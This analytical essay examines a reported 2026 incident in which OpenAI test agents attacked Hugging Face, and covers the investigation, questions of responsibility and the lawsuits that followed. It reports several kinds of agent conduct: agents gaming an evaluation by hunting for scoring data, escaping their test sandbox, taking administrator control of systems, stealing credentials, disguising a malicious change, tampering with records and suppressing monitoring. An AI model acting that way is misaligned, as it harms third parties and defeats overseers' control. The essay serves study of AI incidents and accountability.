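The 2026 attack on Hugging Face complicates the idea that a higher chance of detection discourages violations. An agent with an impossible task had no honest way to pass, and the prospect of detection led many agents to work on concealment. The attack grew out of this work, mainly because the agents hoped to find information there about the scoring.

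The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts had gaps and captured a little over 90% of it.

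OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so they could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators saw agents try to do this and saw no attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from after 13 July. If OpenAI had lodged a tamper-evident record of the board's contents with an outsider each day, anyone could have checked whether earlier messages had changed.

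Even the agents had trouble telling who had written what. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but no independent evidence linked the key to a particular agent. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

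The investigators could compare two records, since a message on the board should match an action in an agent's transcript. But OpenAI supplied both, so Hugging Face's records are a better check on OpenAI. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time.

### An analyst that had taken part

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for any team to read in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose copies had carried out the attack. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

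They caught several errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the first analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

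The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they say they might have missed some. Their doubt seems justified, though it matters less for the board's existence and the approximate number of agents on it, which are easy to check by other means. Claims about why agents joined depend much more on the model's interpretation.

For example, the analysis agents examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. They tagged 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. They judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

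### Who set the terms of the investigation

The investigators' work at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned how complete this selection was, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some the investigators already had. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have missed most of the evidence.

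OpenAI defined the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of message boards in training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's response. An earlier METR post had described what an independent investigation could examine after such an incident. Three questions from that post were missing from this investigation: whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Finding the root cause requires answering the last question.

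OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, but the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than a hundred. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

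They also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs the subject's permission faces this problem. A court order or a legal duty to admit investigators would reduce it.

California has been much less satisfied with what OpenAI disclosed. Its Attorney General sued the company in November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI had made only 27 of these public,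 according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report citing NBC.

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the main model, either. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it. Deactivating and encrypting the model was a sensible way to prevent more harm, but it means that no investigator can test causes by replaying the attack.

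### How the two companies identified the source

OpenAI gives the following account of what happened before and after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken administrator control of the software store, and takes it offline |
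| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

Hugging Face therefore knew it had been attacked at least a week before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. The California Attorney General gives a different account, alleging that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. The difference matters because it determines whether OpenAI's monitoring eventually worked or the victim had to alert OpenAI. Dated copies of the first messages between the companies would probably show which account is correct.

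Planting markers and searching vendors' logs for them, as proposed, might have shortened the delay. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents reading Hugging Face's data, so a search for a distinctive piece of that data could have found those transcripts. Hugging Face would still have had to guess which vendors to ask, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

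Wijk and colleagues revised some early conclusions about individual agents as more evidence became available. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage in a joint project, but it referred to an agent. They were also unsure at first whether each name belonged to one agent. They could trace almost any message to its author only on their third visit, when they had a much fuller set of transcripts. Accounts of the attack's purpose still differ. SGGP reports that Hugging Face described the attack as an attempt to obtain answers to the test, whereas the investigators think information about the scoring was a more important motive.

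### Responsibility among copies of one model

The agents played different parts. One started the main message board to ask for help with an impossible task. Another, with a much larger budget, took over its research and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. A third agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and, a day later, found the first way to extract data from the company's servers. A fourth was the first to run code on those servers and then helped direct the others.

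At least one agent declined to take part, reasoning that the activity was malicious. Another decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but it kept using the stolen credentials. Such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Many had noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. Most of them would probably count as directly disobedient under the classification of breaches described earlier.

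About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies share trained parameters but differ in their tasks, budgets and what they have read. If one copy does not find a way in, another may well find it later. There is good evidence of this, since agents set up a second message board about five hours after the first without knowing that the first existed, and OpenAI says that two agents independently gained the same deep access to their test machines on 9 July.

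This makes a single copy's degree of responsibility hard to interpret. Suppose 480 agents attacked and any one of them could have done the damage alone. Each would have a degree of 1/480. If an investigator instead treats the model as one actor whose disposition controlled all the copies, the model's degree is 1. The second figure is more useful for deciding what to repair, because OpenAI can retrain or withdraw a model, while stopping one copy leaves the others with the same tendencies.

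The two models also appear to have behaved differently. Of the 1,196 transcripts from the board, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers were copies of the internal model, about three in five of its copies on the board attacked, compared with about three in ten of Sol's. These figures are rough, and the copies may have had different tasks or stopped running at different times. But comparing models in this way can reveal more about the cause than ranking 700 agents.

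Individual attribution is still useful. An engineer needs a copy's transcript to find out why that copy refused, and a victim needs to know which agents hold its stolen data. But individual attribution makes little sense as a basis for punishment, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July and could no longer be penalised.

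### Developer, staff and suppliers

Responsibility for the attack could fall on several people and companies besides the agents. JFrog, which made the software store, had sold a product with unknown flaws. Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses, and some of its users had exposed their credentials online. ExploitGym's developers had included tasks that nobody could solve. All of these contributed to the attack, but OpenAI had by far the most control over the agents. It trained the models, switched off their usual safeguards for the test, gave the agents shared access to the store and relied on the store as part of the barrier between them and the internet. According to Wijk and colleagues, the store does not seem to have been designed to keep users' activity separate.

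Within OpenAI, it seems fairer to hold the company responsible for how it passed on warnings than to single out the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June. Those staff had linked the activity to an improvised message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the board's significance even in early July. The knowledge was therefore spread across teams, which is the problem of many hands within one firm.

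The warnings also weaken any claim that the incident left a responsibility gap. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents in this evaluation had taken over an internal system, and it resumed testing two days later. In its defence, it had blocked the known route, removed the shared credential from new work and switched to a fresh copy of the store, and the agents then used a different flaw that nobody had reported. But these repairs did not address the agents' tendency to look for such routes.

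The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete mistake but disputed the state's description of the company's conduct, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He argued that some risks emerge only when a system meets real conditions. This is a reason to test such systems, but it also makes containment during the tests more important.

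### What the victims received

Hugging Face received a warning to replace exposed credentials and, on the same day, an explanation of who had attacked it. In late July, it also asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and computing power worth 100 million dollars. OpenAI had agreed to neither when Constantin (2026) reported the requests on 27 July in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not intend to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The companies do not appear to have announced a settlement since.

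Two days after that report on Hugging Face's demands, OpenAI agreed to let outside investigators from METR examine its records, which included much of the evidence Hugging Face had asked for. A published summary helps Hugging Face understand the attack, but complete records would be more useful for checking which data the agents copied and where they sent it.

The company's users may need reparation more than the company does. SGGP reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Restitution is rarely possible after a leak, so those customers could at best receive prompt notice, help protecting themselves and compensation for any loss. It is unclear what they received.

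Most of the visible repair has been changes at OpenAI. The company says it has tightened controls on its agents and built more isolated test environments, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Infobae reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work only on security. These changes are guarantees against repetition, and they need outside verification. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the account of the state's claims in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

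OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but it was slower to give notice in Australia. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The affected systems included a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, at least ten days later and more than two months after the access. A delay may be more serious when the data concerns people's health, because patients cannot take precautions against a leak they have not heard about.

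### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits seek to change OpenAI's conduct. One, filed by September, asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again and argues that the company is responsible for what they do. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit without merit. California filed the other on 16 November, after serving a subpoena in October. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in Californian law is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

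In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem may be a good argument for general rules, but it does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care. No court had ruled on the state's claims when the suit began. IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 losses of control are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

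California wants court-ordered changes, civil penalties, and for OpenAI to surrender the profits and return the money or property it gained through the alleged misconduct. Hugging Face would probably receive little of this, because OpenAI did not gain the money that Hugging Face lost rebuilding its servers, and civil penalties normally go to public funds.

The penalties could depend on how a court counts the agents. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI entities. The total would be $5,000 if the whole attack counted as one violation, or $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents committed a separate one. Even the higher figure is only 3.5% of the value of the computing power that Hugging Face requested, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.
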